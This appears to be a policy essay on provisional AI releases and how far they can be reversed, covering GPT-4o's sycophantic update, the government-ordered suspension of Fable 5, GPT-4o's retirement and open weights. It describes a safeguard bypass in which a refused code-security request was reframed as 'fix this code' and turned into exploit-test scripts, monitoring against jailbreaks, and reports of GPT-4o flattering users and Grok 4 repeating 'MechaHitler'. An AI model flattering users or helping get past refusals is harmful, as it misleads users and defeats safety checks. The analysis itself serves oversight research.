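|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good, but none designed to track sycophancy |
| Safety tests | Focused mostly on malicious users, with some questions on topics such as suicide and health |
| Hands-on testing by staff experts | Some thought the model "felt" slightly off, but nobody explicitly reported sycophancy |
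| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like it |

OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but that work had not become part of the release process. OpenAI used outside red-teamers only for frontier models and risky new products, and it expected this update to be fairly subtle. By contrast, outside red-teamers had versions of the original GPT-4o from early March 2024, about two and a half months before its launch, according to miclchen.

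OpenAI had good results but uneasy experts, and it released the update because the trial users liked it. It later called this "the wrong call". Willison (2025) thought the biggest mistake was letting automated tests and user trials overrule the experts. A company can't easily cancel every release that gives a few testers a vague bad feeling, but OpenAI could have treated the feeling as a reason to design a specific test. Researchers can test for sycophancy by having a model respond to people who are plainly wrong.

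OpenAI started the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. It watched early use and user feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear the model was misbehaving. Late that night the company changed the system prompt (the instructions the model receives before each conversation), which reduced much of the problem. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

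The trial with a small number of users was itself a provisional release with a comparison group, and its result was wrong. OpenAI had measured whether people liked the responses, and people easily like sycophantic ones. In the earlier formula, *d* was close to zero for this fault, so a trial with ten times as many users would probably have made the company more confident in its mistake. The trial was also poorly suited to detecting a harm that builds up over time. In its first statement, reposted on its forum as *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI conceded that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

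Users exposed the fault within three days of the full release, when they could complain in their own words instead of only rating answers. OpenAI then promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let behavioural problems block a release even when the measurements looked good. It also planned to invite volunteers to try some updates early and give direct feedback, which might have caught this fault while affecting far fewer people.

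### Which risks live use can reveal

Reviewers learn most from live use when a fault is common, people notice it quickly and each case does little damage. Mistaken refusals are the best example, because the user knows the request was honest, sees the refusal at once and usually loses only a few minutes. Most ordinary errors of tone and reliability are similar, although an agent that deletes the wrong files can destroy days of someone's work.

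| Risk | When somebody is likely to notice | What a short preview can teach |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing honest requests | At once | The rate, within hours or days |
| Flattery or strange behaviour in long chats | Within days, if someone reads the conversations | A good deal, if reviewers look beyond ratings |
| Unreliable work or unwanted actions by agents | From minutes to weeks | The common failures |
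| Emotional dependence | After months | Very little |
| Help with hacking | After weeks or never, because the victims are strangers | Some attempts, but mostly not by serious attackers |
| Help with a biological weapon | Perhaps only after an attack | Almost nothing about the rate |

A provisional release is a bad way to find out whether a system can help cause a catastrophe, because even one catastrophe would do too much harm. A clean record is also weak evidence of safety, because attempts to cause a catastrophe are rare and the people making them try to hide. Reviewers can still learn from failed attempts, such as blocked requests for help with a weapon, but the most skilled attackers are the least likely to be among those blocked.

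OpenAI's defence against hacking relies on serious attacks taking dozens or hundreds of exchanges with the model. If monitoring had an independent 10% chance of catching each exchange, an attacker would get through 50 undetected only about 0.5% of the time. The calculation no longer holds for an attacker who has found a universal jailbreak and can use it at every step, so OpenAI concentrates on these.

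General release exposes a system to attackers whom a preview leaves out, and people reported a bypass of Fable 5's safeguards within days of its launch. But anyone who finds a bypass can use it until the developer fixes it, and may never report it. Paying outsiders to attack the safeguards before release teaches reviewers much the same thing at less risk.

### What reviewers need from a preview

Without logs, reviewers can count complaints but not the harms that nobody complained about. Logs should also show which requests came from the same person, since a thousand requests from one user are weaker evidence than one request from each of a thousand users. OpenAI lets companies that build on its models attach an identifier for each of their own users, but does not require it. Some business customers also have agreements under which OpenAI keeps none of their data, so safety reviewers may learn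 almost nothing from those customers' use.

A preview should also have a stated question and a stated result that would delay wider release. OpenAI asked a good question about honest users, and a small preview could have answered it. If the safeguards mistakenly blocked 1% of legitimate requests, reviewers would need about 9,500 independent legitimate requests to measure that rate to within 0.2 percentage points. The partners in the earlier example would send that many in a few hours. A real study would need more because requests from the same company resemble each other, but 13 days should be plenty. OpenAI did not say what rate of mistaken blocks would be too high. Drug researchers register a trial's main outcome before it begins so that they cannot pick a more flattering one afterwards, and an AI developer could do the same.

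To know whether a new model caused a problem, reviewers need a control group that uses the old one over the same period. Detecting small differences requires large groups. To have an 80% chance of confirming the rise in forbidden sexual content that OpenAI predicted, from 0.05% to 0.07%, reviewers would need about 235,000 conversations with each model. They also need the same kind of evidence about both models. AISI saw Sol's full reasoning but not that of the earlier models, so OpenAI advised caution about comparisons that relied on it. Reviewers can't use a control group for some questions, because no developer should remove its protections against weapons-related requests for a random half of its users.

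Outsiders need access too, because a developer that wants to launch is a poor judge of whether its preview went well. AISI's work on GPT-5.6 shows how much a tester can find when the developer gives it access to its safeguards, but the public knows the results mainly through OpenAI's summary. Outside reviewers could also examine a sample of preview logs under confidentiality rules and judge which blocks were mistaken and which harms the monitoring missed. At a minimum, a developer could publish the number of partners, tasks run, blocks and incidents, so that anyone could calculate the bound from real figures instead of assumed ones.

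## How far a release can be reversed

Reviewers' findings from a provisional release are useful only if somebody can still act on them. For example, OpenAI could withdraw its sycophantic GPT-4o update, but not the advice it had already given users. Reversing a release can mean undoing four things: access to the system, copies of its weights, the spread of outputs and knowledge from it, and users' dependence on it.

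| What needs reversing | Who can do it | How fast | What may remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to a hosted model | The developer, or a government that orders it to act | Hours | Everything users have already made or learned |
| Copies of the weights | Nobody, once strangers have them | Never completely | Every private copy |
| Outputs and knowledge | Mostly other people, such as programmers who fix a flaw the model found | Days to years | Anything that only an attacker knows about |
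| Dependence | Users, if they have time and a good replacement | Weeks to months | Attachment, and work built around the old model |

Only access is fully under the developer's control.

### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and the less restricted Mythos 5 to trusted partners. It had told the US government the date several times and heard no objection, a source close to the company said in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Officials were already uneasy about who could use the technology. The Decoder's *Alleged China ties at SK Telecom alarmed US officials*, summarising a WIRED report, says that the White House had told Anthropic to cut off SK Telecom, a South Korean partner with alleged links to China. Anthropic complied at once, though SK Telecom denied the links.

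On Thursday evening Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called officials about a report in which Amazon researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies contacted the government that evening or the next morning. Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. According to Axios' source at Anthropic, the government called at 1 p.m., gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, and cited a national security threat without giving further details.

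At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department forbidding it to give any foreign national, including those on its own staff, access to either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone. Users lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m., less than five hours after the letter arrived.

The department used export control law, which normally governs goods and technology that leave the country. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes this as the first use of such controls to restrict access to an AI model. The law applies more clearly to model weights than to a chatbot. *Is Access to Fable an Export?* (Harvard Law Review) notes that users of a hosted model receive only its answers, not its weights or source code, and expresses doubt that such access counts as an export.

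### What the Amazon researchers had found

Neither Amazon nor the government published the technical case against Fable 5. The most detailed independent description is in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, by Katie Moussouris, a security specialist to whom Anthropic gave the report. She writes that the researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. They asked three Claude models to review the code for security issues, and Fable 5 refused. They then asked the models to "fix this code" and, in several manual steps, turned the results into scripts that test whether the repairs work.

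Anthropic argued that this was ordinary defensive work. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published on the day of the shutdown, the company said the technique had revealed a few minor flaws that other public models could find without any bypass. It added that withdrawing models over narrow jailbreaks would halt new releases across the industry. In a later post, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, but every model it tested could do the same, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

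David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, gave the government's side in a statement quoted in thezvi's *American Government Takes Down Claude*. He argued that Fable 5 is Mythos with guardrails, so if the guardrails fail, the public gets Mythos's hacking abilities. He said Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the government had acted reluctantly. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the company had been "overly confident".

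Outside security experts mostly sided with Anthropic. In Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, said officials were alarmed by Fable 5's ability to write a "proof of concept", code that shows a flaw is real. He said only Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview could turn such code into a fully autonomous attack. More than 100 people soon signed an open letter asking the government to reverse its decision, according to SC Media's *100 plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access*. Many of them work at companies that use these models for defence, so they had a stake in the outcome as well as relevant expertise.

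On the published evidence, Anthropic and its supporters have the better case about this bypass, but the government's broader worry was reasonable. Only the safeguards separated the public from a much more dangerous system, and AISI had made progress towards a universal jailbreak before launch. The bypass was found within days, and the fact that it was harmless gives little reason to expect that nobody will find a harmful one.

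### How the models came back

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a limited group. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that the group included more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Fable 5 remained unavailable, although it had the stronger safeguards. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic restored public access to Fable 5 the next day, nineteen days after the shutdown.

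By then, Anthropic had trained a new classifier to block the technique in Amazon's report, and said it worked in over 99% of cases. The company also said that CAISI, the government's testing body, had tried both the old and new safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong. That opinion is hard to reconcile with the claim that the original safeguards were weak enough to justify an emergency shutdown, though Anthropic is the source for it.

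The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, and passes them to the weaker Opus 4.8. Anthropic did not publish how many. Moussouris objected in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that this is defenders' daily work, and that most organisations will never qualify for Mythos. Anthropic had always set its safeguards to block some probably harmless requests as a safety margin, and had made this margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. Widening it further made one narrow technique harder to use, but also hindered people who had done nothing wrong.

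Anthropic also promised the government that it would look for security risks, cooperate on procedures for future models and report malicious activity, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, kept the power to reimpose the controls.

### Switching off a model and making it stay off

The shutdown worked technically, in that one company ended worldwide access to a hosted model in an evening. But the company could not cut off only some users, because it knew too little about who they were. Mythos 5 could return first because it went to organisations that Anthropic and the government could identify. A developer that has checked who its users are can remove one group and keep serving the rest, an advantage of limited previews that their supporters could emphasise more.

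The shutdown did not undo what people had done with Fable 5 in the three days before it. Anyone who had used the model to find a flaw in somebody else's software still knew about the flaw. The 30-day retention rule at least allowed Anthropic to search for misuse afterward. We don't know whether the shutdown prevented any harm, since nobody has published a case of harm from the bypass.

Withdrawal was much harder than switching off a server. Anthropic resisted doing it voluntarily, and the government had to use an untested legal theory to force it. Customers could go back to Opus 4.8, yet within days a large part of the security profession was asking for the return of Fable 5, which had been public for only three days. Some European lawmakers called Washington's power over the models a "kill switch" and a reason for Europe to build its own AI. Forrester's *Total Recall*, written for business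 customers, treated the possibility of losing a model with little warning as a new kind of risk.

### GPT-4o and the problem of dependence

OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default model on 7 August 2025. GPT-4o had been the default for 451 days, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). OpenAI gave ordinary users no notice period. The old model disappeared as soon as an account received GPT-5, and existing conversations reopened in the new one (Willison, 2025). On 8 August, Altman promised to bring GPT-4o back for Plus subscribers. By 12 August all paying users could choose it again, and Altman had promised plenty of notice before any future removal.

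*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 English-language posts with the hashtag #keep4o during the first nine days. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o, for example as a companion, and 13% described depending on it for work. One person called its sudden loss "a huge blow to business". Japanese users reacted similarly, and one quoted in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) described crying all morning.

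Lai's percentages describe people who joined a protest, not ChatGPT's users in general, and the posts came from only 381 accounts. But a small group was enough to change OpenAI's decision within about a day. Many complaints were also about how the company had removed the model. Lai found that posts describing the change as forced on users were more likely to mention rights and consent. A notice period and a choice of replacement might therefore have made the removal easier, although this kind of study cannot establish cause and effect.

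GPT-4o stayed in ChatGPT for another six months. In September 2025 OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could switch conversations on sensitive or emotional topics to a different model, regardless of which model the user had picked. This was a partial withdrawal, aimed at the conversations where GPT-4o seemed most likely to do harm. Wu reports that the switching became another grievance.

On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. OpenAI (2026) said that newer models now had the warmth and creative ability users had asked for, and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That could be hundreds of thousands of people, according to *Inside OpenAI's decision to kill the AI model that people loved*, a Wall Street Journal article republished by To Vima. Only paying users could select the model, so its share among them must have been higher.

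This time OpenAI did not reverse its decision. Protests continued, and *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that some people were trying to recreate the model for themselves. OpenAI had made this easier by keeping GPT-4o available to programmers through its API.

The Journal's sources said that OpenAI retired the model partly because it had found the potential for harm difficult to contain. In 2025 the company had also listed less unhealthy emotional reliance among GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o. Because its first attempt to remove GPT-4o had failed, it spent six months offering a model it considered worse in this respect. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its withdrawal, which makes attachment a safety problem. If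 so, the people harmed by their dependence on a model may fight hardest to keep it. But this is not grounds to dismiss all the protesters, since a business that has spent months building its work around a model has an ordinary reason to object.

### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the general problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, society can change it easily but does not yet know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, people and industries depend on the technology so much that changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was an early British royal commission on the motor car, which thought the worst problem was dust from untarred roads. Nobody could have foreseen the later effects well enough to justify controls, and by the time they were obvious, cities depended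 on cars.

The Anthropic and OpenAI withdrawals show the two sides of this dilemma. Officials acted against Fable 5 after three days, when few people depended on it, but their only evidence was one disputed report. OpenAI knew far more about GPT-4o after fifteen months of use, but had to restore it less than a week after removing it.

Provisional deployment is an attempt to learn about a system while it is still easy to withdraw. It works if reviewers discover problems faster than users come to depend on the system. This usually happens with mistaken refusals but not with emotional reliance, because by the time reviewers can detect the reliance, withdrawing the system would take it away from people who already rely on it. Reviewers have even less time when a launch is as unexpectedly popular as ChatGPT's.

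Collingridge advised choosing technologies and policies that people can correct quickly and cheaply when they turn out to be wrong, since he did not think better forecasting would solve the problem. Developers of an AI preview would not need to predict which fault will appear to follow this advice. They would keep the previous model running, limit the number of users, tell them when access will end, and make it easy to export their work.

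### Open weights

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up nearly all of this flexibility. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 7 August 2025 and brought it back within days. On 5 August, it had released two open-weights models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, under a licence that lets anyone download, modify and sell them. OpenAI could remove these models from its own website, but it could not withdraw copies that others had already downloaded.

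OpenAI had postponed the release in July for more safety tests, and Altman wrote that once weights are out, "they can't be pulled back". The company then trained a version of the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, as a well-equipped attacker might, and concluded that even this version fell short of its "High" level of risk. A hosted preview would not have required this test, but it is the right kind for an irreversible release because users can train the safeguards away. However, it can only estimate what attackers could do with the methods of 2025. Training methods and the tools used with the weights will improve, and OpenAI cannot respond by tightening access.

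Developers and governments can still limit the use of a model somewhat after an open release. The largest models need expensive hardware, so most people use them through hosting companies, which can remove them. A developer can also publish a better model and hope that people move to it. Neither step stops a determined person with a copy and enough computing power from running the original.

In Anthropic's tests during the Fable 5 dispute, the Chinese open-weights model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws that Fable 5 had found and wrote the same demonstration. If the US government had decided that this ability was too dangerous for the public, it could have removed Fable 5 but not the copies of Kimi that people already had. The same limit would apply to the power proposed in the AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of Congress introduced in July 2026, according to DW's *US floats AI 'kill switch'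 to stop rogue AI models* (2026).

Some users value open weights mainly because they cannot be withdrawn. *Open Platforms Beat Power Plays* reports that the suspension of Fable 5 led many governments, including American allies, to discuss how to secure AI that Washington could not take away. A hospital or foreign ministry that runs its own copy cannot lose it to a Commerce Department letter or a product decision at OpenAI. No form of release can fully satisfy both reviewers who want to be able to withdraw a system and customers who want to be sure that nobody will.

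### Stolen weights and imitation

A developer can also lose control of a model if someone steals its weights, so a preview is reversible only if the weights are secure. Theft spreads the model less widely than open release, at least at first, but the developer may not know it has happened. Withdrawing the official version would then end honest users' access without stopping the thief from running the stolen copy.

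Competitors with ordinary access to a model can also copy some of its abilities through distillation, which means sending it many questions and training their own model on the answers. Stanford researchers reported in March 2023 that they had spent less than $500 on 52,000 examples written by an OpenAI model and used them to train a small version of Meta's LLaMA. They took the public demo of the resulting model, Alpaca, offline within days, but they had already published the examples and the code, so others could repeat the work.

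Imitations of this kind often copied the original's style better than its knowledge. Distillation works better with models that write out their reasoning. In January 2025 DeepSeek trained smaller open-weights models on about 800,000 examples, most of them written with its R1 model. One of the smaller models, with 32 billion parameters, beat OpenAI's o1-mini on several tests. DeepSeek was distilling its own model, but an outsider with enough of a model's answers could use the same method. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories of extracting abilities from Claude.

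The more answers a model gives before it is withdrawn, the more of its ability may survive through distillation, which is the training of other models on those answers. Fable 5's classifiers check for attempts to copy it, and three days was a short time to collect answers. Moussouris thought the suspension had inconvenienced Chinese developers without slowing them down, because they could keep using GPT-5.5 and other models.

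### A rule for deciding

A simple calculation shows how much reversibility an early release needs. Let *b* be the benefit of earlier use and *v* the value of its lessons, the *D* and *L* of the earlier comparisons. Let *p* be the chance that the system proves unsafe. In this rule, *r* is the chance that withdrawal then comes in time, *c* is the cost of withdrawing it, and *H* is the harm if withdrawal comes too late. Early release is favoured when

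*b* + *v* > *p*[*rc* + (1 − *r*)*H*].

The left side is the benefit of early release, and the right side is the expected loss from it. If the system proves unsafe, society bears either the losses from a timely withdrawal or the harm.

With the hypothetical values *b* = 10, *v* = 5, *p* = 0.05, *c* = 20 and *H* = 1,000, dividing both sides by *p* gives 300 > 20*r* + 1,000(1 − *r*), or 980*r* > 700. Early release is worthwhile if *r*, the chance of timely withdrawal, is above about 0.71. The table changes one number at a time.

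| Change to the example | Chance of timely withdrawal needed |
|---|---|
| None | 0.71 |
| The system is less likely to be unsafe (*p* = 0.02) | 0.26 |
| Use teaches nothing new (*v* = 0) | 0.82 |
| The system is more likely to be unsafe (*p* = 0.10) | 0.87 |
| Withdrawal is more expensive (*c* = 200) | 0.88 |
| The possible harm is greater (*H* = 10,000) | 0.97 |

With open weights, *r* is close to zero, and the expected harm in the original example is 50 against a gain of 15. The release would make sense only if the chance of serious trouble were below 1.5%. A limited preview is much easier to justify. If it brings 30% of the benefit and 1% of the harm, as in the earlier example, the gain is 3 and the expected harm is at most 0.5, even if nobody learns anything from the preview or can withdraw it.

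Developers may overestimate *r* if they consider only how fast they can switch a model off. Before that, someone must notice the problem and someone with authority must agree to act. If each of these three steps has a 90% chance of happening in time, *r* is about 0.73, barely enough to justify release in the example. At 85% each, *r* is about 0.61, and the release should wait. The shutdown of Fable 5 took a few hours, but the argument over whether there was a serious problem lasted more than two weeks.

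The rule also assumes that waiting is perfectly safe. If a longer review would find only half of the dangerous faults, waiting avoids only half of the expected harm, and the required *r* falls to 0.41. The required *r* rises if a government or developer might withdraw a safe system. A 10% chance of such a false alarm raises it from 0.71 to 0.75. Anthropic would say that the withdrawal of Fable 5 was a false alarm.

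The calculation also leaves out who gains and who suffers. The developer and its customers receive most of *b*, while *H* may fall on people who never used the system. An average is a poor guide when *H* is a catastrophe that society could not recover from, because no number of successful releases would make up for it.

Finally, *c* and *r* change during the release. As people come to depend on the system, withdrawal costs more and managers become less willing to order it, so estimates made on launch day are usually too optimistic. In the example, once withdrawal costs 300 or more, the release would not be justified even if the company were certain to act in time. The company should therefore use the expected cost on the day reviewers expect to know whether the system is safe.

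## How often provisional AI releases became permanent

A system gets harder to withdraw the longer people use it, so it matters how often developers let a provisional release continue without making a decision about it. A release is permanent by default if the system reaches general or indefinite use and nobody has recorded a decision that the missing part of its safety review is complete. The record could be a system card, a test report or a public statement. A company may also have an internal memo, but outsiders can't see those to count them.

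Provisional releases can end in other ways. A system graduates if the developer supplies what was missing by the time it opens access to everyone. Before that happens, the developer may replace the system with a newer model or withdraw it without a replacement. Sometimes the developer still calls the product a "beta" after everyone who wants it has it, which at least acknowledges that something is unfinished.

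### Twelve releases

The table covers twelve releases, including three that had no provisional label but lacked part of their published review. The last column shows the number of days from first outside use to the end state or, for Grok 4, to the missing report.

| Release | Label | Start | Missing at the start | When it arrived | End state | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Research preview | 30 Nov 2022 | A published report on the model's risks and tests | Never for the original model | General use, label dropped during 2023 | No recorded end |
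| o1-preview | Preview | 12 Sep 2024 | Nothing announced, card on day one | Not applicable | Replaced by o1 | 84 |
| Claude's computer use | Public beta | 22 Oct 2024 | A dependable defence against instructions hidden in web pages | Partly, in later system cards | Still a beta in November 2025 | 398 or more |
| Operator | Research preview | 23 Jan 2025 | Nothing announced, card on day one | Not applicable | Replaced by ChatGPT agent | 175 |
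| Deep Research | None, top subscription tier first | 2 Feb 2025 | System card and some further tests | 25 Feb 2025 | Graduated | 23 |
| GPT-4.5 | Research preview | 27 Feb 2025 | Nothing announced, card on day one | Not applicable | Replaced in the API by GPT-4.1 | 137 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Experimental, then preview | 25 Mar 2025 | Model card and dangerous-capability results | 16 April and by 9 May 2025 | Graduated | 84 |
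| Grok 4 | None | 9 Jul 2025 | Any published safety report | 20 Aug 2025 | General use from day one | 42 |
| Claude for Chrome | Research preview | 26 Aug 2025 | A dependable defence against hidden instructions | Better test results in November 2025 | Open to all paying users as a beta | 114, label kept |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | None | 5 Mar 2026 | Published safety tests of the Pro version | Never for this version | General use from day one | No recorded end |
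| Claude Mythos Preview | Limited preview | 7 Apr 2026 | Safeguards fit for general release | 9 June 2026, for its successor | Replaced by Mythos 5 | 63 |
| GPT-5.6 | Limited preview | 26 Jun 2026 | Published results of outside safeguard tests | 9 July 2026 | Graduated | 13 |

Of the twelve releases, four were replaced by newer models, three moved to full release, and two kept their provisional label. Grok 4 went straight into general use before its report was published. ChatGPT and GPT-5.4 Pro became permanent by default. Developers withdrew none of the twelve without offering a successor.

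Two out of twelve is 17%, but this estimate is unreliable. Even if the twelve were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 2% to 48%. The sample is not random, since seven of the releases come from OpenAI and three from Anthropic, and several were included because journalists noticed a missing document. It leaves out releases whose gaps nobody noticed.

The count also depends on the definitions. If "ChatGPT" means the model people used in November 2022, newer models replaced it and only one release in the table became permanent by default. If permanence includes both a label that stays on for a year and a report that arrives after general release, Claude's computer use and Grok 4 bring the total to four.

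Labels such as "preview" were a poor guide to whether safety documentation was missing. OpenAI called o1-preview, Operator and GPT-4.5 previews, but published system cards for all three on the first day. Deep Research, Grok 4 and GPT-5.4 Pro had no such label and no card of their own on the first day. A search for unfinished reviews using the word "preview" would have missed half of the clearest cases.

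### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental to the public for free on 25 March 2025 and promoted it as a leader on common benchmarks, but published no model card. Nolan and Kahn (2025) pointed out in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that Google had promised the White House in 2023 to publish a report with every major release more powerful than existing models, and had made similar promises at a summit in Seoul in 2024.

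A Google spokesperson said on 2 April that the company had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". The next day, the head of product for Gemini told TechCrunch that there was no model card because Google considered the release "experimental", according to the timeline in *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* by PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful AI. On this view, the "experimental" label postponed Google's duty to publish, even though anyone could use the model.

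Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) appeared on 16 April, 22 days after the model's release. It was six pages long and left the results on dangerous capabilities for a later report, "coming soon". Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington think tank, called the document "meager". In Kahn and Nolan (2025), *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*, he suggested that Google either had not finished its safety tests or had decided to withhold the results until full release. Google denied that it had broken its commitments.

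Google had published the dangerous-capability results by 9 May, in an updated model card. Google sets "critical capability levels" at which a model could pose a significant risk of severe harm, and lower alert thresholds as an early warning. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached none of the critical levels, but did reach the alert threshold for help with cyberattacks. Google responded by planning more frequent tests and faster work on safeguards. Users had access to the model for up to six weeks before they could read about the alert.

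The updated card also explains how a company can release a model before that model's dangerous-capability results are in. Google assumes that if one model stays below the alert thresholds, models developed before the next round of tests will stay below the critical levels. It wrote that its evaluations of Gemini 2.0 had given it confidence about Gemini 2.5. The assumption held, since the new model reached no critical level. But it makes each release depend partly on a review of the previous model, and the assumption is least reliable when a new model is unexpectedly capable.

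Google took longer to provide the missing information about outside testers. PauseAI reports that Google added a mention of "third party external testers" on 28 April without naming them. In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing the company of a breach of trust. Google replied that AISI and other outsiders had tested Gemini 2.5, as Nolan (2025) reports in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*. TIME reported that AISI received the model only after its release. Both statements can be true, but if TIME's report is right, AISI's testing could not have informed the decision to release the model.

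Google Cloud's *Gemini 2.5 Pro* dates the model's move from provisional release to general availability to 17 June, and Google published a longer technical report that month. The lawmakers asked Google to define deployment as the moment a model becomes publicly accessible, which would stop a developer from using a label like "experimental" to delay its report. Parallel Parliament's *Google* (2025) records a milder response from a British minister, who said the government expected all signatories to keep to the voluntary Seoul commitments.

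### Deep Research

OpenAI launched Deep Research on 2 February 2025 for subscribers to ChatGPT Pro, its most expensive individual plan. The system searches the web for up to half an hour and writes a report with citations. In *Introducing deep research* (2025), OpenAI promised "even more rigorous testing" over the following weeks and expected to extend access to the cheaper Plus plan in about a month, if the system kept passing its safety checks.

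OpenAI published no system card with the launch post. A day later it added a note saying that it had completed its safety tests and governance reviews for the limited release, had rated the underlying model a "Medium" risk, and would publish a card when it gave access to subscribers on the cheaper Plus plan. Two days after that, before publishing the card, it extended access to Pro users in Britain, Switzerland and the European Economic Area.

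OpenAI published its *Deep Research System Card* on 25 February 2025 and opened Deep Research to Plus users the same day. One of the main risks was prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page to make the system give a false answer or leak a user's data. In tests with text, between 1.5% and 4% of these attacks succeeded before OpenAI added its defences, and at most about 0.5% afterwards. OpenAI warned in the card that real attacks would sometimes be more advanced than its tests. It also wrote that the original testing had revealed ways to improve its methods, and that it had run more human and automated tests of selected risks before the wider release.

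Deep Research came closer than most releases to what provisional deployment is supposed to be. OpenAI said that the system card was missing, tied its publication to a specific expansion of access, and published it within 23 days. But OpenAI published the card at the same time as it gave Plus users access, so nobody outside the company could read the evidence and object beforehand.

The product has also kept changing since it graduated. OpenAI added a cheaper version based on a different model in April 2025, a visual browser in July, and connections to outside applications in February 2026. The card from February 2025 describes an early version of o3 with fewer tools, so it only partly covers the later product.

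### Grok 4

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025 without a safety report or a provisional label. It had also signed the Seoul commitments. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, asked whether a system card existed or would appear, and xAI did not answer. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and advises xAI, wrote that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but gave no results.

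Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at the rival company Anthropic, called the lack of a report "reckless". Users had found that Grok 4 searched for Musk's opinions before answering some political questions. When users asked for its surname, it searched the web and sometimes answered "MechaHitler", repeating a joke about an earlier version of Grok that had praised Hitler the week before. xAI said it had investigated at once and changed the model's instructions.

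On 20 August, six weeks after the launch, xAI published a model card. It reported that Grok 4 had expert-level abilities in biology and described filters that block requests for help with biological and chemical weapons. These were the facts outsiders had most needed in July. xAI may have known this before the release, as Hendrycks's statement suggests, but outsiders had no way to tell during that time.

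Grok 4 met the definition of permanent by default until xAI published its model card. Outside pressure may have influenced xAI to publish, though it never gave that as its reason. If journalists had dropped the story after a week, the company would have had little to lose by not publishing the card.

### OpenAI's Pro models

OpenAI sells "Pro" versions of its main models to people who will pay and wait for the best possible answer. A Pro version runs the same trained model on a problem several times in parallel, then combines the results or selects from them. If a single attempt succeeds 10% of the time, at least one of ten independent attempts will succeed 65% of the time (1 − 0.9¹⁰), and a system that can recognise the good attempt will return it.

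In March 2026, Mahajan and a co-author pointed out in *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* that OpenAI had released GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Pro on the same day, but that its *GPT‑5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) covered only GPT-5.4 Thinking. They noticed the gap after accidentally testing GPT-5.2 Pro, instead of the ordinary version, on biology tasks. The Pro version did much better than they expected, and they could find no published safety results to compare with theirs. They thought it highly unlikely that GPT-5.4 Pro posed a catastrophic risk, largely because of the safeguards OpenAI applies to its hosted models.

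Mahajan and the co-author soon corrected part of the post. They had described Pro as a separate model, and readers pointed out that the practice went back at least to o3-pro in June 2025, which Epoch AI ranked first among the 121 models it was then tracking. OpenAI had explained the practice at the time and again later. Commenters on the post quoted its statement that o3-pro used the same underlying model as o3, so o3's card applied. For GPT-5, OpenAI treated the ordinary model's results as "strong proxies" for the Pro version and did not repeat most tests, but it tested the Pro version in biology because the ordinary model was already close to the "High" threshold.

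OpenAI's reasoning is partly persuasive. A malicious customer can run the ordinary model many times and pick the best answer, so a good review of that model should already allow for this. But the review does so only if the testers tried this with a comparable amount of computing. Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, objected to the missing o3-pro card, arguing that a *system* card should cover more than the model. He thought a company should say so if it judged further tests a poor use of time.

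OpenAI explained its approach more clearly in April 2026, in the system card for GPT-5.5. It generally relies on the ordinary model's results, but tests the Pro version separately where the extra computing could materially change the risks or the safeguards needed. The rule is reasonable, but OpenAI published it 49 days after releasing GPT-5.4 Pro. The table lists GPT-5.4 Pro as "permanent by default" because, when OpenAI put the system on sale, it did not publish its judgement that no review was missing. OpenAI would dispute the entry on the basis of that judgement.

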